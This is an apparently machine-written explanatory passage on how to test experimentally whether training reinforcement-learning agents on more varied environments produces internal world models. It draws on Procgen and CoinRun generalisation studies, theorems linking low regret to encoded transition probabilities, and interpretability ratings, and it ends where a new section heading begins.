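# Experimental designs for testing whether environmental variety produces internal world models

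## The question and the parts of an experiment that could answer it

In research on artificial agents, a world model is information inside an agent that can be used to predict how its actions will affect its environment. Engineers sometimes build one in as a separate component that they train to predict. An implicit world model arises without such a component, in a network that nobody trained to predict its environment. Theorems imply that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of tasks must have some kind of world model. The most direct of these is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). Experiments are needed to test whether training in varied environments produces a world model in a real network.

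*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced 16 small video games, including Maze, in which the player is a mouse that must reach the only piece of cheese. Suppose two agents with identical networks play Maze for equally long, one on the same 100 mazes and the other on 100,000, and both end up finding the cheese in nearly every maze they practised on. The question is whether only the second agent has learned how mazes work.

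Cobbe and colleagues ran a comparison much like this one. For each game they made training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels (a level is one fixed instance of a game, such as one maze layout), trained agents for 200 million timesteps on each set, and then scored them on levels outside it. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In *Latent learning* (2025), agents trained on 100 gridworld maps generalised far worse than agents trained on 3,072. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) found in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a sizeable gap remained even with 20,000 training mazes in a game where the agent sees only the squares near it. But these results are all scores, and networks that work differently inside could get the same score on new mazes.

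### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In Maze, the agent gets a small colour picture of the whole maze at each timestep and picks a move. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into moves. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come.

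Neither a policy nor a value function has to contain a prediction of what happens next. A value function that scores each available move can rank "left" above "right" at a junction without any information about which square "left" leads to. An agent is model-free if it learns only to act or to estimate reward and has no built-in component that predicts the environment. The agents in the Maze comparison were model-free.

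Model-free agents give the more interesting test because they can show whether environmental variety produces a world model that designers did not build in. When designers supply a model, or a module that learns one, they know where it is and how it got there, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025). Many designers want such a module for agents that must work in kitchens, warehouses and laboratories, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predictive models may help a single policy adapt across these settings.

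Procedural generation, in which a program creates levels at random, lets an experimenter set the amount of variety. The Maze program uses Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method for linking points into a network without loops, to generate mazes from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25. It can supply as many training mazes as the experimenter wants, and new ones for the test.

### What a world model has to support

The smallest possible world model of a maze predicts only that a step into an open square moves the mouse there and a step into a wall does not. This holds in every maze, so the agent trained on 100 mazes gets as much practice with it as the agent trained on 100,000. Predictions over many steps are more informative, such as predicting that the left branch at a junction reaches a dead end after twelve moves. An experimenter who wants to credit an agent with a world model therefore has to specify which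 predictions the model must support and how far ahead.

Li and colleagues offer the most careful criteria for finding a model inside a network. They look for an internal state from which a simple function can recover a simplified state of the world, and they add three conditions to rule out trivial cases. The model must be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function recovers the same facts from the raw input. It must be "emergent", meaning that the facts are not already in the output the task requires. And it should be "causal", meaning that it affects what the network does. The first condition matters a good deal in Maze, because the walls are visible in the picture, so finding their layout in the network's early layers shows very little.

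Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to future work. The definition at the start of this section is stronger than theirs because it includes those effects. A network could represent the current maze accurately and still have no information about how a move would change the mouse's position.

### The rival explanations

The simplest alternative to a world model is a memorised sequence of actions. The games in the set are deterministic, so the same moves in the same level always have the same result, and an agent could in principle replay them without observing the game. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order. An agent moved to the next level when it succeeded, and the run ended when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the experimenters shuffled the order, the agents' performance showed that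 they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

A lookup table is a stored list of situations with a move beside each. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, observes that no finite amount of testing excludes a table on behaviour alone, since for any finite set of inputs some table gives the right outputs. The size of the program can exclude it. If a table has N entries in all, inputs and outputs together, and the i-th distinct entry occurs nᵢ times, then its shortest encoding takes

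Σ nᵢ log₂(N / nᵢ) bits.

In Maze, the largest maze has at most 625 squares where the mouse can stand, so 100 mazes contain at most 62,500 situations and 100,000 mazes at most 62.5 million. If each of the four moves is right equally often, the formula gives about 1.2 million bits for a table covering 100 mazes and about 1.9 billion for one covering 100,000. A network of one million 32-bit weights holds 32 million bits, which is enough for the smaller table but not the larger one.

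A commenter on Harwood's post pointed out that a program can collapse many inputs into one before it consults a table. In that case, the number of distinct outputs is a safer guide to the table's minimum size, but it is nearly useless for Maze, which has only four useful moves. Harwood replied that a program with such a first step has already captured something about the function it computes. That seems right, but it also means that the size argument rules out only a plain table.

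The hardest alternative to a world model to rule out is a set of local rules of thumb. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) gives the standard example of "stay against the left wall", which always leads to the exit in a maze without loops. Kruskal's algorithm produces such mazes, so a mouse that followed this rule and remembered which way it last moved would, given enough time, find the cheese in all 100,000 training mazes and in every new one. It would take long detours, so we could detect the rule by measuring regret (how far performance falls short of the best possible), but not by counting the cheeses found. An agent can even score points without seeing the maze. When Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent with its view blanked out, it still scored 4 out of a maximum of 10 in Maze, presumably because some of the mazes are tiny.

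Real networks may well combine an internal world model with shortcuts. Li and colleagues cite work on a network that learned to play Othello, in which researchers found both an internal model of the board and brittle shortcuts. Experimenters should therefore expect an answer in degrees and report how much of the agent's behaviour the internal model accounts for.

### Why good play does not settle the matter

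Suppose the agent trained on 100,000 mazes takes the shortest route through every new maze. That rules out the memorised sequence, the plain table and following the left-hand wall. The agent could still be using another local procedure, in which it treats every square with walls on three sides as solid (except the squares with the mouse and the cheese), repeats this until nothing changes, and then follows the one corridor left. Whether this procedure amounts to a world model depends on what else one could predict from the information in it, which the route alone does not show.

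Systems can produce the same behavior in different ways. *Behavior versus structure*, by the research group Dovetail, illustrates this with quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by different steps. Li and colleagues make the same point with a tic-tac-toe program that could predict every next board perfectly by looking up move sequences, though it would be odd to say that the program has a model of the game. The distinction matters even if the outputs agree on every test, which one commenter on Harwood's post doubted, because no one tests every situation. Two agents with equal scores in training may behave quite differently in an environment outside it, depending on their internal structure.

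### Where the question comes from

In AI safety research, this gap between behaviour and inner workings is the subject of the agent-like structure problem, the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Scott Garrabrant posed it in a short 2019 post, according to *Agent structure problem*, another Dovetail page. The best-known version is in John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). Its conjecture is that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes very probably contains a world model and a search process. Wentworth requires the world model to be a distinct subsystem that takes in observations, updates itself, and answers queries from the search process, with little other contact with the rest of the system. A proof that a system merely behaves as if it had a world model would not count.

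The experiments on variety test only the world-model half of this claim, and in a weaker form, since they look for information about the world and not for a separate module. An example from Alex Flint, in the comments on Wentworth's post, supports using the weaker form. He described an agent that samples many candidate models of the world, adjusts its plan slightly based on each one, weighted by how well the model fits the data, and then discards the models. In the long run, it should reach the same plan as an agent with an explicit model, but its overall picture of the world would never be stored anywhere an inspector could find it. Flint added that the most efficient version of such an agent might still keep modelling and planning separate, though nobody in the exchange could show that it would.

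*What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?*, by Thane Ruthenis, asks when an environment leads agents to model it. It assumes that an agent can store a limited number of solutions, and that an action which works in one situation tends to work in similar ones. As long as most new situations are close to a stored one, the agent can reuse the stored solution. If they are typically too far away, training will favour an agent that works out the state of its environment and computes a response. The effect of the number of levels therefore depends on how different they are and how much the network can store. This argument gives a reason for agents to learn the present state, which again is less than predicting the effects of actions. It also doesn't quite fit a result from Cobbe and colleagues, who found that larger networks, which have more room to memorise, generalised better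 from the same 500 levels. Larger networks may simply learn better features, but the finding is a reason not to treat memory size as the only factor.

Altair's formalisation comes closest to a plan for an experiment. Given a class of environments and a class of policies, one runs every policy in every environment, discards the policies that perform below a threshold or take too long to describe, and asks how much agent structure the remaining ones have. Altair hoped to prove that this amount must increase as the filter becomes stricter, and thought a disproof would be equally exciting. He also listed weaker possible theorems, including one that well-performing policies end up containing a model of their environment. Later theorems are steps towards that result. Nayebi (2026) derives a predictive internal state from low average regret. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic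 analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculate how much information about its world an optimal policy carries, but make no claim about the form that information takes.

### The parts of the experiment

In a laboratory version of Altair's scheme, the training levels represent the class of environments, and training acts as the filter. The experimenter varies the environments and must specify how they differ. Going from 100 mazes to 100,000 adds layouts without changing the effect of each move, whereas changing the controls or the physics varies what a world model is supposed to capture. The experimenter can also vary the length of training and the test conditions.

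The network, the learning algorithm and the total amount of experience should stay the same across the comparison. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025), a study of networks that learn to predict their environments, kept the training data for a pole-balancing task at 25.6 million timesteps in total so that the amount of data would not affect the comparison. With a fixed total, however, adding environments reduces the practice in each one, and no design removes this problem entirely. If the total is 200 million timesteps, an agent trained on 100 mazes gets 2 million timesteps in each, while an agent trained on 100,000 mazes gets 2,000.

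The first of three kinds of measurement is performance in held-out environments, which the experimenter uses only for testing. The other two are of the trained system's internals.

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to read a chosen fact about the environment from a network's activations. Activations are the numbers the network's units produce as it runs. If the probe works on mazes it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the fact in readable form, though the agent may not use it.

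In a causal intervention, the researcher changes one thing in a network's activations, weights or input and observes how the output changes. Li and colleagues discuss an example in which researchers held a single unit of a text-predicting network at zero and the network generated negative product reviews. When they held the unit at one, it generated positive reviews.

The claim under test is that variety produces the world model, and several results would count against it:

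- The agent with 100 mazes has as good a model as the agent with 100,000. Variety did not make the difference, whatever the scores on new mazes.
- The agent with 100,000 mazes has the better model, but the advantage disappears when the experimenter stops the other agent's training early. Too much practice on each maze would then be the likelier cause.
- Probes recover the predictions, and altering them leaves the agent's moves as they were. The information is present and idle.
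- The agent with 100,000 mazes plays new ones well, and neither probes nor interventions turn up any predictions in it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because of agents like Flint's, whose model is nowhere in storage.

None of these would refute the conjecture in general. Wentworth requires a disproof to hold in every framework that plausibly describes the real world, which is a higher standard than he sets for a proof. A negative result from one maze game would count against the claim only for that kind of agent and variety.

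## What the theorems predict and what they leave to experiment

In the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, the "model" is just the controller's policy, which may take the same action in every state. As Richens and colleagues explain, the theorem therefore does not prove what people have long suspected and many readers think it proves, that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. Newer theorems start from an agent's regret, which an experimenter can at least estimate, and derive how accurate a model the agent must contain. In the main 2024 theorem, the agent has to cope with changes in its environment while its goal stays the same. The main 2025 theorem changes the goal instead and keeps the environment fixed.

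### Low regret when the environment changes

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an environment as a set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes a decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and some of the variables. A distribution shift is an intervention on the variables, such as fixing one at a constant value or flipping it. A mixture of shifts applies one shift with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which shift or mixture it faces but gets no practice under it.

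Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent makes the best decision under every such shift and mixture, its decisions determine all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that influence the utility, directly or through other variables. The proof covers almost all environments. One exception is an environment where a variable alters the spread of the utility but never its average. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model. The errors in this model grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and it may lack weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to compute low-regret decisions under any shift.

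One of their illustrations is a doctor deciding whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but treatments can remove them. Suppose that, once X is gone, giving the painkiller is worth 3 points if the patient has Y and −1 if not, and withholding it is worth 0. An observer knows these values and wants to find p, the share of patients who have Y once X is gone.

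If every patient has had treatment for X, the painkiller is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points on average. If every patient has had treatment for both diseases, it is worth −1, so the doctor withholds it. Now mix the two shifts, so that a patient has had the first treatment with probability q and the double treatment otherwise, and the doctor can't tell which. The average value of the painkiller becomes

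q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1.

The doctor should withhold it while q is below 1/(4p) and give it when q is higher. If she switches at q = 0.625, then p = 1/(4 × 0.625) = 0.4. The observer has found out how common Y is after the removal of X without examining a single patient. (If p were below a quarter, she would withhold the painkiller under both shifts, and the observer would need a different second shift, one in which every patient has Y.)

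Repeating the procedure with X forced to be present gives a second probability for Y. If it differs from 0.4, then X affects Y. Repeating both steps with the diseases swapped brings the total to four probabilities, which are enough to determine the direction of causation and how often the diseases occur together. A doctor who tolerates a loss of up to 0.1 points could switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875, so the observer could conclude only that p lies between about 0.36 and 0.44.

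Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They simulated an imperfect agent by letting it choose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. When that regret was 30% of the difference in utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right direction of causation in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging for studies of imperfect agents, but the simulation involved no training and no network.

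The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with shifts in every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still encode some causal knowledge, but less of it. The theorem also requires that no single policy be best in every environment, because an agent could follow such a policy and do the task perfectly while knowing nothing. Finally, the agent's decision must not change the variables on which its utility depends. A program that labels images meets this condition, but an agent in Maze doesn't, because every move changes where the mouse is.

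### Low regret on many goals in one environment

The 2025 theorem is about agents whose actions do change their environment. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the current state in full and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal can be a chain of sub-goals, such as getting to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between chains. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest chain.

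The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, an agent must reach a goal at least 72% of the time if the best agent would reach it 80% of the time. Let P be the probability that a given action in state s leads to state s′. If the agent's failure rate is at most δ on every goal up to depth n, and n is greater than 1, then its policy determines an estimate P̂ with

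|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5), the largest possible error is:

| Depth of goals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent that reaches goals of depth 1,001 only a tenth as often as the best agent must encode a model about as accurate as that of an agent that is nearly perfect at depth 101. For rare events, however, the permitted error can exceed the event's probability. With P = 0.01, depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. When an action always has the same result, as a move in Maze does, P is 0 or 1 and the permitted error is zero.

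### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The proof works by giving the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to find out that rate. The experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. If it makes one first move, the door must then open on at most k of its next ten pushes. If it makes a different first move, the door must open on more than k of them. The first move serves only to show which outcome the robot is betting on.

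The experimenter raises k from zero until the robot switches its bet from "more than k" to "at most k". With ten pushes, the best robot bets on "more than six" at k = 6, because that has a probability of 0.65. At k = 7 it switches, because "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62. The estimate is the value of k at the switch minus 0.5, divided by the number of pushes, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. With a hundred pushes, the best robot switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. With ten pushes, a robot with a failure rate of up to 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could range from 0.55 to 0.75.

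Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push adds two sub-goals (pushing the door, then getting the required result) and the opening move adds one. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole table of transition probabilities. The proof requires an agent to do well only on these bets, not on every conceivable goal.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from records of random behaviour between 500 and 10,000 timesteps long, with ten agents at each of 11 lengths. The algorithm then queried each agent with goals of increasing depth. This table gives the mean error in the transition probabilities it recovered:

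| Depth of goals | Agents with 500 timesteps | Agents with 10,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly helped, presumably because by then the limit was what the agent had learned. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about δ. The algorithm still recovered a fairly accurate model as long as the agent's average regret on long goals was low. The error was also roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the depth an agent could handle, as the theorem suggests.

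However, this experiment provides very little evidence about whether variety produces a model. Richens and colleagues varied the amount of experience in one environment and did not train any agent on a range of environments. The agents were also model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its record and planned with them, so it had a model by design, and longer records directly made that model more accurate. The test does show that the algorithm can recover a model from choices alone, because it had no access to the agents' estimates.

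### What follows for goals of depth one

The bound gives no information at n = 1, where its denominator is zero, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate result for goals that the agent must achieve with its next action. An agent can be optimal at all of these goals without encoding any transition probability, because it only needs to know which action is best for each target. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every list of best actions is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. The agent's choices may show that pushing a door is at least as likely to open it as kicking it is, but not how likely either one is.

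Depth counts sub-goals, not moves, so reaching the cheese in Maze is a single sub-goal even if it takes sixty moves. The bound gives no information about this task, and the separate result doesn't cover it either, since the cheese is rarely one move away. The 2025 theorem therefore doesn't imply that a good Maze player contains a model. To apply the theorem, an experimenter has to give the agent chains of sub-goals, such as visiting two marked squares in a stated order before going to the cheese, and tell it which chain to carry out.

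Handling new environments also takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. Richens and colleagues describe a state with two parts, X and Y, where X affects Y within the same timestep. To reach goals, an agent needs only the joint probabilities of the next X and Y. If someone then intervenes on Y, the agent also needs to know whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and the joint probabilities are almost always compatible with both. Researchers who vary only goals or only environments therefore shouldn't expect the model that the other kind of variation requires.

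### What later theorems relax

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the 2024 theorem to tasks in which the agent's actions affect the environment. Richens and Everitt had expected this to be possible, since they had excluded such tasks mainly to simplify the proofs. This is probably the most important extension for experiments on games, because actions in a game normally affect the environment.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Many trained agents instead choose at random, with learned probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to these agents if δ is below one half. The condition makes sense because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or goal, and then carries out its choice perfectly, achieves at least half the best possible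 success rate without knowing anything. The guarantee is also weaker. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the permitted error is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes, and shows that goals with two alternative chains are enough.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with average regret over the bets. Average regret is much closer to what experimenters measure, since hardly any trained agent has a guaranteed minimum performance on every goal. The argument relies on lopsided bets, because an agent loses nothing by choosing either side of an even bet, so its choice there carries no information. When the chances are 75 to 25, an agent with regret of at most 0.1 on that bet can put at most 15% of its probability on the worse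 side. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent gets lopsided bets wrong, and its choices on those bets are enough to estimate the transition probability.

In a simplified form of Nayebi's bound, which counts bets of 75 to 25 or steeper as lopsided, the mean error is at most

1.73/√n + 1.5 × (average regret),

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Here n is the number of attempts in a bet. With average regret of 0.05, this gives about 0.25 for 100 attempts and 0.09 for 10,000. Only the first term shrinks as the bets get longer. The original theorem guarantees an arbitrarily accurate model for any failure rate below 1, provided the goals are deep enough. With average regret that guarantee disappears, since an agent may do well overall and be hopeless at the bets about a few particular transitions.

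Under partial observation, low regret no longer implies that the agent encodes the true transition probabilities, because two environments with different hidden workings can look the same to an agent on every goal up to a given depth. Nayebi proves instead that an agent with low average regret can't treat two histories as the same if they call for clearly different bets about what it will observe next. So in a game where the agent sees only nearby squares, the theory predicts a memory that separates situations with different futures, but this memory may fall short of a correct map.

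Nayebi also shows that an agent that is optimal on all the bets may still be unable to answer some questions. For example, a machine might have two buttons and a light that comes on half the time whichever button one presses. A hidden coin toss might control the light by itself, or switching buttons might reverse the effect of the toss. The probabilities are the same in both cases. But if the light comes on, it would also have come on with the other button in the first case, and would have stayed off in the second. An experimenter should therefore not count an agent's inability to answer such questions as evidence that it has no world model.

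### From varied training to competence

None of these proofs involves training. They assume an agent that already has low regret, so they would apply equally to a hand-written policy. The claim under test in an experiment is that varied training makes the agent competent and that a competent agent must contain a model, but the theorems support only the second part.

Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, because it can't generalise without one. They add that this incentive doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn one, because the training data may not contain the necessary information. For example, a program that learns to predict a label from some features can, with enough examples from one setting, learn exactly how often each label occurs with each feature, but it may still have no way of telling which causes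 which. More examples from the same setting won't help, but examples of the features from a changed setting can, even without labels.

Variety could therefore help both by supplying information that a single environment lacks and by penalising agents that don't use it. If the controls work the same way in every training maze, an agent gets no evidence about what happens when "left" and "right" are swapped, however many mazes it sees.

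The first half of the claim can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a network that is too small or a training run that is too short. The theorems don't apply to the resulting agent because it isn't competent. Its incompetence doesn't show that it lacks a model, however, because, as Richens and colleagues note, an agent could have an accurate model and plan badly with it. Their algorithm might then miss the model, while a probe might find it. An experiment therefore has to measure variety, competence and the model separately, which raises further problems about which of them causes which.

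### Recoverable from choices or used by the network

A sceptic can accept every theorem and still deny that the agent has a world model in any interesting sense. The algorithm calculates transition probabilities from the agent's choices among thousands of bets, so perhaps the model exists only in the experimenter's results. For example, a lookup table that is correct for every goal and every history satisfies the assumptions, and the algorithm recovers accurate transition probabilities from it, yet no part of the table predicts anything. Richens and colleagues concede the main point. Their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but they make no claim that the agent plans with it or about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

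The best reply is that the information must come from the agent's policy, because that is the algorithm's only input and the same algorithm works for every agent and environment the theorem covers. With a probe, which learns from examples, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe, but this algorithm has no parameters to fit to the agent. Since the network's activations produce its choices, any information recoverable from the choices must also be in the network. Even the sceptic's table encodes a number near 0.7, because its answers to the bets about the sticking door are "more than" for every k up to 6 and "at most" from 7 onwards.

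This reply succeeds for a world model in the sense used here, which requires only the information. It doesn't establish that the network has a component that makes such predictions, or that its choices depend on one. The number of possible goals doesn't establish this either. That number grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes, so no real network could store an answer to each goal, and a network that handles them all must compress them somehow. Consulting a model would be an efficient way to do so, but there may be other ways. The theorems also need good performance on only a small set of bets, for which a table could be quite short.

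Nayebi's result about memory comes closer to showing that the agent uses what it remembers. If two histories require different bets, the difference between the two memory states must affect the agent's output, or the bets would be the same. The result still concerns differences between situations, and it doesn't establish how the network computes its choices from them. Only interventions on the network's activations can settle that.

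The algorithm of Richens and colleagues recovers the true workings of the environment because they assume that the agent performs well in it. If we assume instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, with the same bound on the error. An experimenter who runs it on a half-trained agent and gets wrong probabilities might therefore have found a mistaken model, or an agent that acts on no consistent model at all. Checking whether the recovered probabilities predict the agent's choices on other goals would help to distinguish these cases.

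### Three predictions that an experiment can check

Greater variety in training should produce a more accurate world model. In the theorems, the permitted error shrinks as regret falls and as the goals get longer, so if variety lowers regret on new environments or goals, the recovered transition probabilities should get closer to the truth. This doesn't strictly follow, because the theorems only set an upper bound on the error, and an agent with a high bound may still be accurate. The prediction also requires the assumption that training teaches a network roughly what it needs and not much more. A failed prediction would therefore count against variety as the cause but wouldn't contradict the theorems.

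That assumption also underlies the prediction that a network will model only the features that vary and matter. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers variables that influence the utility, and it requires the agent to cope with shifts in them. In a maze game, an agent could ignore wall colour if it varied between levels but didn't affect the reward. If floor friction affected the reward but never varied, the agent could rely on habits suited to that one value. Once friction varies during training, those habits are no longer enough, and the agent should come to encode it. One could test this by training two groups of agents on equal numbers of levels, varying friction for one group and colour for the other, and then looking for information about both features in each group.

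According to the 2025 theorem, an agent that must carry out many different chains of sub-goals on a floor with constant friction still has to encode what its moves do there. An agent may therefore need to encode a feature that never varies if its goals are diverse enough, so a study has to keep the goals the same in both groups. The theorems set a minimum for what an agent encodes, so finding extra information, such as colour in the agents that never needed it, wouldn't contradict them. It would count against the idea that agents keep only the information that variety makes necessary.

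The strictest prediction is that every competent agent should have a world model. Where the theorems' assumptions hold exactly, this is proven, so an apparent exception would mean that someone had made a mistake or that an assumption had failed. Experiments have to settle whether the prediction also holds for agents that are competent by the usual measure, a high average score on new levels. The wall-following mouse could score well without a map, but it would fail a test that required it to visit several squares in a stated order by a short route. A real counterexample would be a trained agent that also passed this harder test, in levels it had never seen, while its choices implied incorrect predictions about the effects of its moves.

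## Varying the number of levels in a procedurally generated game

The simplest way to test whether variety gives an agent a better world model is to change only the number of training levels and then look inside the networks. Jacob Hilton and colleagues ran nearly this test in 2020 with CoinRun, a game in which the player must get from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end while avoiding buzzsaws, enemies and chasms. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and rated how easily a person could understand what each network detected. Other researchers had already measured how the number of levels affects scores, and their results help in interpreting the ratings.

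### Scores on new levels

CoinRun first appeared in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, whose main experiment compared sets of 100 to 16,000 levels with an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million timesteps, and the researchers ran everything five times with new training sets. They used two networks, a basic one with three convolutional layers (which look for the same small patterns all over the picture) and a deeper one. This table gives the percentage of levels that the agents completed:

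| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Basic network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.0 |

With the deeper network, the performance gap between training levels and new ones fell below one percentage point at 8,000 training levels. In the mazes from the same study, reaching that gap took 64,000 levels. How many levels are enough depends on both the game and the network.

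More levels can also improve an agent's score on the training levels themselves. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The researchers attribute the rise to the easy levels in a large set, where the agent can learn skills it needs for the hard ones. Cobbe and colleagues also saw training scores rise with more levels in many of the 16 games in their Procgen set. When they trained their standard agent on a single hand-picked hard level in each of eight games, it scored zero in all eight after 200 million timesteps. But in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), training scores fell slightly as the number of levels went from 1 to 10,000, although the gap between scores on training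 and new levels still narrowed.

Variety and competence can therefore change together, which makes it harder to compare networks. Hilton and colleagues largely avoided this problem because every agent in their comparison completed more than 99% of its own training levels.

### What the CoinRun agents detected

The network had five convolutional layers and no memory. At each timestep it received one 64 × 64 picture and produced a move and a value estimate, which in CoinRun is roughly the probability of completing the level. Two small squares in the corner of the picture showed the player's horizontal and vertical speed, so the network could choose a move from a single frame.

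To find out what the network detected, Hilton and colleagues calculated how much each activation in its third layer contributed to the value estimate. If A stands for the layer's activations and F for the part of the network that turns them into a value estimate, the contributions are

A × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα,

with the multiplication done separately for each activation. The integral averages how sensitive the estimate is to an activation while the whole layer rises from zero to its actual level, and the contributions add up to F(A) − F(0). The researchers then compressed the layer's 32 channels into a handful of features, using a standard technique called non-negative matrix factorisation, and looked at the pieces of game pictures that activated each feature most strongly.

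An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels failed about one level in 200. Several of its features matched objects such as buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left. Buzzsaws generally lowered the value estimate and coins raised it. The method also helped explain mistakes. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single timestep because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

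By contrast, an agent trained on only 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many timesteps were left. Its features also picked out irrelevant objects in the background.

For the full comparison, Hilton and colleagues trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers independently scored eight features of each agent without being shown the number of levels. They judged whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. In this table, the success rate is the mean for the two agents, and the mean rating averages the four scores for each number of levels:

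| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable (%), mean | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 3.75 and 52.5 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 12.8 | 6.25 and 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 | 10 and 21.25 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35.0 | 23.75 and 45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 53.75 and 90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 75 and 90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 | 70 and 96.25 |

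From the fewest training levels to the most, success on new levels rose from about 62–64% to over 99%, and the mean rating rose from 20% to 84%. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success rose by 11 points but the ratings didn't rise. Most of their increase came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels. Agents can evidently get noticeably better at new levels before their features become any easier to interpret.

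The raters also disagreed a great deal. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. Without the 52.5%, the mean for 100 levels would be about 9%, and the ratings would rise slightly over the first three sizes instead of falling. With 10,000 levels, the two researchers even disagreed about which of the two agents had the more interpretable features. (Scores such as 8.75% also mean that they must have given partial marks, since eight yes-or-no judgements can only produce multiples of 12.5%.)

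The overall trend holds despite all this. All 12 ratings for agents trained on 10,000 or more levels are higher than any of the 16 ratings for agents trained on 3,000 or fewer. It would take a large and consistent bias to produce that pattern if the networks did not differ.

The ratings are probably somewhat biased, though. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value estimate, because agents trained on fewer levels were better at memorising the time remaining. The researchers also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which made them more likely to find one. They describe the results as primarily illustrative. The scoring rule also penalised features that responded to background objects, and relying on the background is a typical symptom of memorising levels. The ratings are therefore partly another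 measure of overfitting, so some agreement with success on new levels was built in.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

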